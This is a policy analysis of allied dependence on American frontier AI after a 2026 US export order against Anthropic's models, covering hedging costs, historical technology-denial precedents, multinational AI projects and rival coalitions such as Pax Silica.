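| Before any cutoff | 5.8% | $1.2 billion | No |
| After one cutoff | 28% | $5.6 billion | Yes |
| After a cutoff, with a weak guarantee | 14% | $2.9 billion | Yes |
| After a cutoff, with a strong guarantee | 7.5% | $1.5 billion | No |

Good behaviour repairs trust much more slowly than a cutoff destroys it. Without a guarantee, q in this example falls below 10 per cent only after five periods, or 25 years, without a cutoff. A guarantee also works best if it comes early. Once the ally has built its fallback, it has already spent most of the $2 billion and only has to decide whether to keep paying the running costs.

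The price of the fallback matters as much as trust. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for its most sensitive work for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose such a system costs $200 million and would avoid a fifth of the $40 billion loss. It is worth buying once q passes 2.5 per cent, so the ally in the example should have bought it before any cutoff. A fallback that avoids half the loss but costs more than $20 billion is not worth buying as insurance even if a cutoff is certain. This fits the sovereign AI projects so far, most of which are small.

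Hedging can also spread without another cutoff. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks and surely cost each ally far less than $40 billion, but L will grow as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on frontier models. If L doubles to $80 billion, the $2 billion fallback becomes worthwhile at a q of 5 per cent, which is lower than the ally's estimate before anything went wrong.

The fallback may be worse than the ally expects. Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them. A government can also hedge too far by making its own officials use inferior tools. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Alex Karp, chief executive of the American defence-software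 company Palantir, argues that excluding foreign suppliers for political reasons can make armed forces less effective. Karp has an interest in the matter because Palantir sells to European governments, but the loss he describes is real and belongs in K.

### Nuclear weapons, satellites, encryption and fighters

The United States has kept important technologies from its allies before, with very different results. Commentators on the June order chose the four cases below because they resemble AI in some way, so they can show how denial works but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

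British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. This was one reason Britain built its own bomb, though its leaders also wanted one for prestige. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to cooperate again. The Straits Times links the renewed cooperation to Britain's success in developing the technology itself. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made Washington keener on allied help.

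Nuclear history also shows that a security guarantee can discourage allies from building their own weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as states without nuclear weapons. France, whose leaders doubted that Washington would risk an American city to save Paris, tested a bomb in 1960.

An ally would find it harder to do with AI what Britain did with nuclear weapons. A British bomb from the 1950s could still destroy a city years later, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so an ally would have to keep catching up to have anything comparable to offer Washington.

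Satellite navigation is the clearest case of countries building rival systems because they could be denied access to an existing one. For years the US military deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved developing their own system, Galileo, in 2002. Russia revived its system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to cause this duplication, even among allies.

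They probably overstate the role of denial. Russia and China wanted navigation for their own armed forces, and Europe also wanted contracts for its space industry. The timing still supports their argument about promises. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. This was a much stronger commitment than a statement of intent, but by then Europe had already launched its first test satellite, and it continued building its own system.

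Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, did little harm to the alliance. The United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make it compatible with GPS, and ordinary phones can now use both. People could likewise use a European AI model alongside American ones. But navigation satellites last for many years and only have to provide locations, so Europe could match GPS once and then maintain its system. European AI developers would have to match American models that keep improving.

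The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the restrictions neither contained the technology nor produced a single identifiable rival. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, that industry lobbied against the rules, and that the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

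The export controls also led American companies in the 1990s to sell foreigners software with deliberately weak encryption. Many web servers still supported that encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it. American websites were among those exposed. Giving allies a weaker AI model for checking shared software could harm Americans in a similar way.

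AI most closely resembles encryption when developers release model weights, which anyone can copy. Closed models are easier to contain. Anyone can implement an encryption method from a published paper and run it on a cheap computer, but rebuilding a frontier model from a paper takes a great deal of computing power.

The best precedent for successful denial is the F-22, a stealth fighter that Congress barred from export in the late 1990s. Japan wanted it but in 2011 chose the more widely available F-35, as many other allies did. No ally built an equivalent to the F-22 in response. Japan is now developing a new fighter with Britain and Italy, but that project began in 2022 and has several other causes. American secrecy did not stop China from building its own stealth fighter.

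Allies accepted the F-35 because it was a very good aircraft, and several of them had helped to pay for it and build it. Having the F-35 as a substitute made L small in the calculation, so allies had little reason to buy a fallback. The Straits Times predicts a similar pattern for AI, in which the United States guards the best models, allies get the next best, and everyone else gets a version with some abilities removed.

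Such an offer is less attractive in AI for two reasons. First, a slightly worse fighter is still useful in most battles, but a defender whose model misses a single flaw can lose the whole network to an attacker with a better one. Second, an air force keeps the aircraft it has bought, even though it needs American spare parts and software, while Chicago Policy Review points out that Washington and the developer can keep changing what a hosted model does, and who may use it, after the ally has paid.

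American secrecy therefore worked best where allies could get and keep something nearly as good, and worst where they needed the technology, doubted American promises and could afford a substitute. Most allies now need AI and doubt American promises but cannot afford a full substitute, so the most likely result is many partial fallbacks.

### What allied leaders said in June 2026

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued most directly for hedging. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said two days after the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, reports that Carney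 compared the danger of reliance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' dependence on one another spread their losses. Carney also said that Canadian and American officials were still sharing information well.

Carney's reasoning applies even if Washington is not hostile to its allies. The Economist's article suggests that the administration wanted Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone and named foreigners only to achieve that. An ally that believes this has less reason to fear being singled out. But it still lost the service, and q covers a cutoff for any reason.

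The European Commission mainly asked for access. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports its first warning about the controls. Bluewin's *Ursula von der Leyen pour une coopération entre les USA et l'UE* (2026) reports that its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, then called Europe an economic opportunity for the United States and no security risk. When the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met technology executives in Evian, France, on 17 June, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States that Europeans could safely use the best models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Europeans lobbied for recognition as trusted partners and expected to avoid discussing Washington's feud with Anthropic. The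 German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with the American government but said that Europe also had to catch up.

Newsday (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government suddenly switched off access, and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared his concern about a sudden cutoff, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The summit ended without an agreement on trusted partners.

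Leaders also had reasons to sound more willing to leave than they were. Macron had held a call with China's president before the summit, which Matt Pearl of the Washington think tank CSIS reads as an effort to play China off against the United States and gain leverage (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Making China the elephant in the room'*). A government can threaten to hedge to get better terms from its main supplier, and may never carry out the threat if it gets them.

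### Whether spending followed

Much of the money leaders could point to in June predated the order. Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026) describes the strategy as committing billions to public supercomputing and commercial data centres. Carney also warned on 5 June, a week before the order, that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The European Commission also presented its technological sovereignty package in June, before the order.

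In France, most of the money came from abroad. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan by the Japanese company SoftBank to invest up to €75 billion in data centres there. The plan was public by the Monday after the order, so it is very unlikely to have been a response. A foreign-owned data centre protects France only if French users can keep running models in it during a cutoff. Newsday's account of Macron's funding pledge gives no amount.

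European politicians called for European models within days of the order, and commentators looked to France's Mistral. The company was already negotiating with investors when the order arrived. It was in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, according to Mail.ru's *Запрет США на доступ к Anthropic вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде*, which relays a Reuters report.

The June statements are therefore good evidence that allies raised their estimate of q, but only weak evidence that they spent more as a result. Comparing budgets passed after the order with earlier plans would be a better test of whether spending rose. The EU, meanwhile, kept pursuing American access as hard as before. The Commission and ENISA had planned a meeting about Mythos in San Francisco for the day after von der Leyen's speech.

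### What hedging costs the United States

American developers could lose foreign customers, who make up most of their market. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times, though its share of revenue from abroad may differ because businesses pay much more than consumers. The newspaper also reports that Europe's payments to the United States for intellectual property rose fivefold in a decade. American developers need such income to justify their spending on research and data centres. If foreign customers send even part of their work elsewhere, Washington's controls will leave less money to maintain the American lead they are meant to protect.

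Cutoffs also affect the people who build the models. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and The Economist's article warns that freezing research at a leading American laboratory would defeat the policy's purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that, even before the order, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone. The order gave foreign researchers a new reason to work elsewhere, since an employer in London or Toronto does not need an American licence to show them its own models.

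Washington would lose influence as well as income. In the worked example, a cutoff would cost an ally $40 billion if it had no fallback and $20 billion if it had one. Hedging would therefore halve the loss Washington could threaten, including in disputes where it might want the ally's cooperation. Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that US influence could slowly erode in this way if Europe developed competing standards and financial instruments.

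For now, most allies have no comparable alternative to the United States. The Economist estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe, and expects many countries to conclude that they need America more than ever. Chicago Policy Review argues that if Europe turned to China, its dependence would be deeper and harder to contest. These constraints limit how far allies can hedge and give Washington some time to offer terms that its allies would believe.

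## Whether other democracies could build frontier AI without the United States

A fallback makes a cutoff less harmful, but an ally would still need American models for its hardest work. To end that dependence, democracies outside the United States would have to train frontier models themselves. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that these democracies could do this together. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative released the plan seven months before the export order against Anthropic. It is for "bridge powers", states with good researchers, data and computing power, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone.

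### The Oxford plan

Training a frontier model costs the same whether it then serves one country or twenty. Ten states that pooled their money might therefore afford a model that none of them could afford alone, and all ten could use it. Running the model costs more as more people use it, but each country can pay for its own users.

Abecassis and colleagues consider the other options worse. A state that buys American or Chinese services can lose access to them, and the supplier may copy its sensitive data or hold back the best features. Avoiding those services leaves a state behind in productivity and defence. Open-weight models are cheap but less capable than frontier models, and governments may stop developers from releasing the most dangerous ones. If each country backs its own national champion, they duplicate one another's spending on expensive machines.

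The plan names no member states and sets no total budget, though most of the computing power it relies on is European. The partnership would have a few main sites, which could be linked to computers elsewhere, because a strong team needs enough leading researchers in one place. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff and receive proportional rights to the models, an idea borrowed from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Governments would oversee the project, but its appointed managers could act without every member's agreement. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release the weights.

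### Money

Abecassis and colleagues estimate the costs by extending past trends. For training, they start with the cost of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $480 million and multiply by 2.4 each year. For the largest computing cluster, they start with $3 billion and multiply by 1.9 each year.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
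| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The result depends heavily on how fast training costs grow. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that these costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion, three times the figure in the table.

The projection for clusters already looks too low. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and report that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000. At the same price per chip, Colossus 2 would have cost $16 billion to $28 billion. By the summer of 2026, one American company had therefore reached roughly the level projected in the Oxford plan for 2028. The projection for single training runs has held up better. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's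 estimates, expect a run to cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027.

A developer needs far more machines than a single training run requires. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the Fable 5 shutdown, Leicht (2026) also counts the computing power needed for experiments, later stages of training and the coding agents that a developer's own researchers use. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 billion to $300 billion would pay for about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, and the data centres to hold them. Another $25 billion would buy out roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries.

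Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. His figure for the machines fits other estimates. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that each gigawatt of capacity costs nearly $40 billion, for a total of about $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht adds a premium because newcomers would have to hire experienced builders and compete for scarce chips.

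Abecassis and colleagues mention only "tens of billions" for infrastructure. The two estimates differ so much mainly because Leicht estimates the cost of competing with a leading American laboratory for four years, while the Oxford plan covers one training run and one cluster. The plan acknowledges that staying at the frontier takes repeated runs, failed experiments and much more investment.

Rich democracies could afford even the higher sum. Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares it to the special debt packages Germany has already taken on. But he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probably no treasury would happily pay its share. The project would have no obvious customers, and voters or Washington might force it to stop.

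Brookings offers a partial answer to the lack of customers. If governments bound themselves to buy from one another's AI companies, the companies would have a steady income to borrow against. That would help in later years, but someone would still have to pay for the machines before there was a model to sell.

### Chips and electricity

Other democracies are buying AI chips, though in much smaller numbers. Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven non-American banks for a data centre outside Paris (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that India's government-backed computing facility gets all its chips from American firms. The chips in the table are from different generations, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

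| Project | AI chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | SiliconANGLE |
| Jupiter, a German public supercomputer | 24,000 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| India's public facility | 38,000 | Joshi |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Colossus 2, United States | About 550,000 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Leicht's proposed project | About 3 million | Leicht |

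The EU plans four or five gigafactories, which are large data centres for training AI. The Oxford plan expected five by 2027. Together, five would hold slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2 already has, and a sixth of the number Leicht considers necessary. Colossus 2's owner says it plans to reach a million chips.

Pooling existing machines would not close the gap either. The Oxford plan's chart, based on the clusters known in October 2025, shows the other six G7 countries with the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the United States with 1,079,000. Together, the six had about 7 per cent of the American total.

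Abecassis and colleagues reply that a newcomer need not match American scale, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. China is the better example because the same chart shows it with 231,000 chips, about a fifth of the American total, yet its best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. A well-run partnership with several hundred thousand chips might do as well. Its model would still be somewhat behind the frontier, which is worth having but falls short of the plan's promise of parity.

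Nearly all the chips would come from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that sufficient computing power means American chips "in practice" and that their plan assumes continued access to them. If Washington refused new licences, chips that members had already installed would keep working. But the partnership could not replace them with the next generation, and within a few years it would be training on older hardware than its competitors. The plan would still give members more time to react, because they would depend on chip deliveries rather than on a service that Washington can stop within hours.

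Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so five gigafactories would use less than one gigawatt. Industrial power costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which makes training more expensive. Leicht suggests spreading the data centres for the much larger project among places with spare capacity, such as Australia, Scandinavia, Spain, Portugal and France, which has nuclear plants. He notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Mistral's current site has a capacity of 44 megawatts, and the company aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027.

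### Researchers, data and know-how

Abecassis and colleagues are most hopeful about recruiting researchers. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar who come from, or work in, a country other than the United States or China. They think good salaries, large computers and a public purpose could bring many of these researchers home.

The figure of 87 makes this look easier than it is. It includes a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years and has no wish to leave. Citations also measure past academic influence, whereas a frontier laboratory needs engineers who have recently trained very large models. Migration trends do help the plan, since far fewer AI researchers now move to the United States than in 2017.

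A country can have good AI researchers and still not control the models they build if a foreign company employs them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House, a British think tank, now describes Britain's failure to keep the laboratory as a major strategic loss. DeepMind's best models are American products. A partnership that built a strong team would need rules to stop an American company from buying that team.

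Leicht adds that leading researchers regard Europe's and Canada's existing AI companies as failures, so they would not join a project built around those companies. He proposes absorbing the companies' staff into a new organisation, run like an American laboratory and led by people with a record of successful research.

Data is easier to pool. Most of what developers train on is already public, and the expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples. Members could share that cost and add public or industrial records that American companies do not have. If members' privacy laws allow it, those records could give the partnership an advantage in fields such as medicine or manufacturing.

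Know-how is harder to get because leading developers patent little and protect their methods mainly as trade secrets. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money alone can buy what the leading laboratories have learned. Even well-funded companies have struggled. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta, despite abundant chips and data, fell behind partly because it had too few leading researchers, and Leicht reports that xAI now rents some of its computing power to Anthropic.

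The partnership could look for methods that need less computing power, as the Oxford plan recommends. But once American laboratories learned of a better method, they could use it too, and on more chips. Leicht considers this research worth funding as part of a larger portfolio, but calls it a long shot. He expects that a laboratory with more chips and researchers would probably find such a method first.

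### What national programmes have achieved

No government outside the United States and China has come close to the frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold the AI Diffusion rule used for model weights. According to published estimates, neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model with that much compute by the end of July 2026.

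South Korea's A.X K1 shows the distance more exactly. A group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch with government support, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, according to the project list in the CNAS index. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at any one time, and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and then by six:

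6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24

Training A.X K1 therefore took about a fiftieth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The model can be useful without being at the frontier, because it was designed for Korean and anyone may use and modify it commercially.

Smaller models can also outperform better-known ones at a particular task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents. The documents stay under Swiss control, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

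Most projects that governments describe as sovereign involve foreign companies. When CNAS released its index in April 2026, 69 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects had a disclosed foreign partner. By the August update the share had fallen to 63 per cent, because about half of the projects added since January had no disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners involved an American company. Nvidia supplied 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and 14 of the 25 model projects with a disclosed base model used Meta's Llama.

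The drop from 69 to 63 per cent may show that states are becoming more self-reliant, but the figures cover only disclosed partners. Projects also differ in how much they depend on their foreign partners. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "Sovereign AI Cloud", so an order from the US government could affect the service. A state that runs a downloaded copy of Llama on its own machines keeps the model whatever Washington does, although Meta's licence restricts some uses, including most military ones.

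The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, but it has not become independent of the United States. Joshi recounts that it first tried to work with both the United States and China, until the Biden administration restricted exports to it in 2023 over its links with Chinese companies. It then cut back its Chinese partnerships and aligned its security rules with American ones, and in return got a better bargaining position and more reliable access to American technology. A smaller European budget is therefore unlikely to buy independence either.

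Joshi favors "managed interdependence", and her main example is a supercomputer that India and the United Arab Emirates agreed on in February 2026. The UAE provides the money, the American company Cerebras provides the chips, and the computer will be in India and subject to Indian data rules. India gains control over how it uses the computer but still depends on others to pay for and equip it.

Britain has chosen a similar mix. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million national supercomputer. A group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a machine that draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that parity with the frontier is not a stated aim in official British documents.

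European governments are also preparing joint programmes. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that two, one for AI and one for computing infrastructure, were matching partners and would start in at least 17 EU states by early 2027. That month the European Commission presented an action plan to improve Europe's ability to test models and to arrange secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Such plans can take a long time to produce results, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many sovereign AI efforts lack both clear funding and technical expertise.

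### Whether a coalition would hold

Even with the money and the chips, the members would have to stay together for years while Washington had good reasons to divide them. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Their absence would weaken the coalition, since Britain has much of the talent and Japan and South Korea have important positions in the chip supply chain.

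Washington could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave, and threaten the others over trade or defence. Leicht recalls that American negotiators already mixed trade with technology in December 2025, when they brought food-safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. To discourage members from leaving, he would have them make most of their contributions of money and infrastructure at the start, in exchange for shares in the new company that they could not sell early. A government that withdrew would then lose its investment. For that reason, parliaments may refuse to give up control of so much money.

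Schwab and colleagues summarise two of Leicht's other essays as arguing that the urge for sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". Leicht is less absolute in *The Moonshot*, where he accepts that a state should build its own frontier AI if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share them. He thinks the evidence for both conditions is growing. He criticises governments for claiming to seek sovereignty while spending far too little to get it, which he calls "sovereignty theatre".

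He also rejects the cheaper plan of staying a few months behind. A developer that does all its own research but works more slowly pays almost as much as the leader and never has the best product to sell. Copying the leader costs less, but the leader may start hiding what it does. A model that arrives several months late also does not remove the danger if allies fear what American companies could do with an exclusive lead during that time.

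Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. That danger is real, because a government that sees the price may conclude that no smaller effort is worthwhile. Leicht's standard applies to a state that wants to match the United States, but one that only wants to limit its losses in a cutoff can spend far less, as the earlier hedging calculation showed. A model several months old is useful for that purpose.

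Leicht's first choice is for allies to make themselves useful to American companies. Under his "compute-for-access" proposal, a country would let an American developer put a large data centre on its territory, ideally with a gigawatt of power ready within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise in its contract to sell that country the same models it sells in the United States. If Washington then planned to restrict access, the developer would have its own reason to lobby for an exception.

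No country has yet signed such an agreement. The June shutdown suggests how one might fail, because Anthropic obeyed within hours despite its foreign contracts. Leicht answers that Americans lost Fable 5 too, so the promise of equal access would have been kept. Mythos 5.1 is a harder case for him, because Anthropic released it in September to American organisations only. He concedes that a data centre would not be enough to get allies access to models like that, and that they would also have to meet security standards that Washington would probably set.

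### A fallback in layers

Woodward and Rogoyski start from what a state can afford if it gives up on building frontier AI. They recommend using several protections at once, most of which cost millions of dollars, while a frontier developer needs billions. The costs and risks in the table come from them, but they give no separate figure for pooled capacity or negotiated guarantees.

| Protection | Cost | What it protects against | What it cannot replace |
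|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run stored open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign service | The best closed models |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by the global market | General ability at the frontier |
| Testing teams and training for staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use models | Permission to test a new model |
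| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | A supply of models |
| Pooled regional computing | No separate figure | Costs too high for a small state | Imported chips |
| Negotiated guarantees | No separate figure | Sudden loss of the best models | A fallback if the supplier breaks them |

A state needs machines to run a model as much as it needs the stored weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, which would cost $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip that Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters. Excluding electricity and staff, $100 million would buy roughly thirty to fifty such groups of chips. They could serve a government's most sensitive work but not a whole economy. A state that stored the weights but bought no machines would have to rent machines during a crisis, perhaps from the American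 cloud companies it was trying to avoid.

A stored model also becomes outdated, but training a replacement of the same quality gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched two years later for an eighth as much, about $125 million, or less if chips had also become cheaper. A determined group of states could therefore always build a model as good as the previous year's, even if the newest models kept getting more expensive.

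Last year's model is good enough for much of cyber defence, including sorting through security logs, ranking patches by urgency and reviewing ordinary code. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback "a floor, not parity". It is least adequate against an attacker who uses a newer model to find flaws that the older one misses.

They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, to keep an open-weight model as well, and to have staff regularly practise switching to it. An organisation that has never tried switching may discover during a cutoff that its software works only with the American service. The United States follows part of this advice itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control over their own systems.

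Pooling makes these protections affordable for small states. Estonia does not need its own large data centre if it has a firm right to use one in Finland, and the EU already shares supercomputers in this way. A pool would also be much easier to sustain than a frontier project, because members could agree on a machine without agreeing on how to compete with Google. But in a crisis every member would want the machine at once, so they would have to agree beforehand who gets priority.

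Only the United States can give its allies dependable access to the newest American models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a country as well equipped as Britain, the remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical".

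## How coalitions are forming around Washington and Beijing

Much of this diplomacy now takes place in two rival groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Pax Silica has produced two further declarations, which not all of its members have signed. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and aimed mainly at developing countries. The late-November counts in the table come from *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

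| Agreement | Date | Signatories or members |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 6 at first, 26 by late November 2026 |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 |
| WAICO | July 2026 | 29 at first, 37 by late November 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 |

Neither group is yet a full bloc, in which members would share AI inputs or systems on preferential terms and exclude others. Pax Silica does not guarantee its members any chips or models, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

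### How a bloc forms

A bloc usually begins when a leading state offers partners something scarce on better terms than outsiders get. Under a 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gained access to Nvidia's leading chips. In return, it adopted American security standards and offered to pay for data centres and supply them with cheap energy. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth 2025, *International Organization*) uses the deal as an example of a "techno-bloc", a coalition that coordinates control over key AI inputs and excludes others.

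The leading state then sets conditions on members' dealings with its rival. To keep its chips from the rival, it may ask members to drop certain suppliers or investors. The UAE had already cut back its Chinese partnerships to get American technology. Such conditions protect the leading state, but members lose trade.

Coalition members also start to build on the same standards. Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the usual one for AI development, although Nvidia alone controls it. Governments add common rules on security, data and purchasing. These shared standards and rules save money because a system built in one member country works in another.

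Freilich's *Pax Silica*, an article in a partisan magazine, quotes the French economist Julien Pillot, who warns that years of building to American standards could make leaving so expensive that Europe would no longer have a real choice.

A country can become tied to one bloc's AI suppliers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a ministry builds ten AI systems a year to American standards, and moving each one to a rival supplier would cost $2 million. The rival's offer would save the ministry $15 million a year, or $75 million over five years. After three years the ministry has 30 systems, which would cost $60 million to move, so switching is worthwhile. After four years it has 40, which would cost $80 million to move, so it stays. If the ministry had designed its systems to be easier to move, at $1 million each, switching would still be worthwhile after seven years.

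Weymouth explains techno-blocs mainly as a response by governments to the power of a few companies. Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for 65 per cent of the world's contract chip production. Developers such as OpenAI decide who may use their most advanced systems and on what terms. International trade rules are little help to governments because they were written to restrain states and make exceptions for national security. So governments bring the companies into coalitions, offering them markets, energy and stable rules in exchange for access to their technology. Politicians benefit too, since securing that access makes them look competent and may help them stay in office.

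Weymouth's article came out shortly before Washington launched Pax Silica, so the coalition is a useful test of the article's theory. If the theory is right, members should trade what they have for access to technology, companies should help run the coalition, and a state should be able to belong to several coalitions at once.

### What Pax Silica offers its members

The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025, according to the American broadcaster VOA. According to the State Department, Pax Silica is not directed at isolating any country. Its purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", in which a supplier can put pressure on a customer that relies on it. The declaration is not binding, so it does not entitle members to chips, money or a frontier model.

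Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, has described it as a coalition in which each member contributes what it can, whether computing power, minerals, researchers or capital. He told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to this work, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

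The United States has not put much money into Pax Silica. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, about half the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department also invited bids, offering up to $50 million, for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama and let approved shipments through customs faster. This is the clearest case so far of Pax Silica offering preferential treatment, but the treatment would go to shippers of goods, not users of models.

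The European Union joined Washington's AI coalition on 23 June, eleven days after the export order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed the same day. Brookings reports that France at first opposed joining. EU governments had reached a preliminary agreement to join at the beginning of June, before the order, so the timing is less humiliating than it looks, even though Washington was blocking its access to Mythos when the EU joined. If the Commission then tried to get access to Mythos in exchange for its signature, it failed, since the EU's cyber-security agency waited until September to get it.

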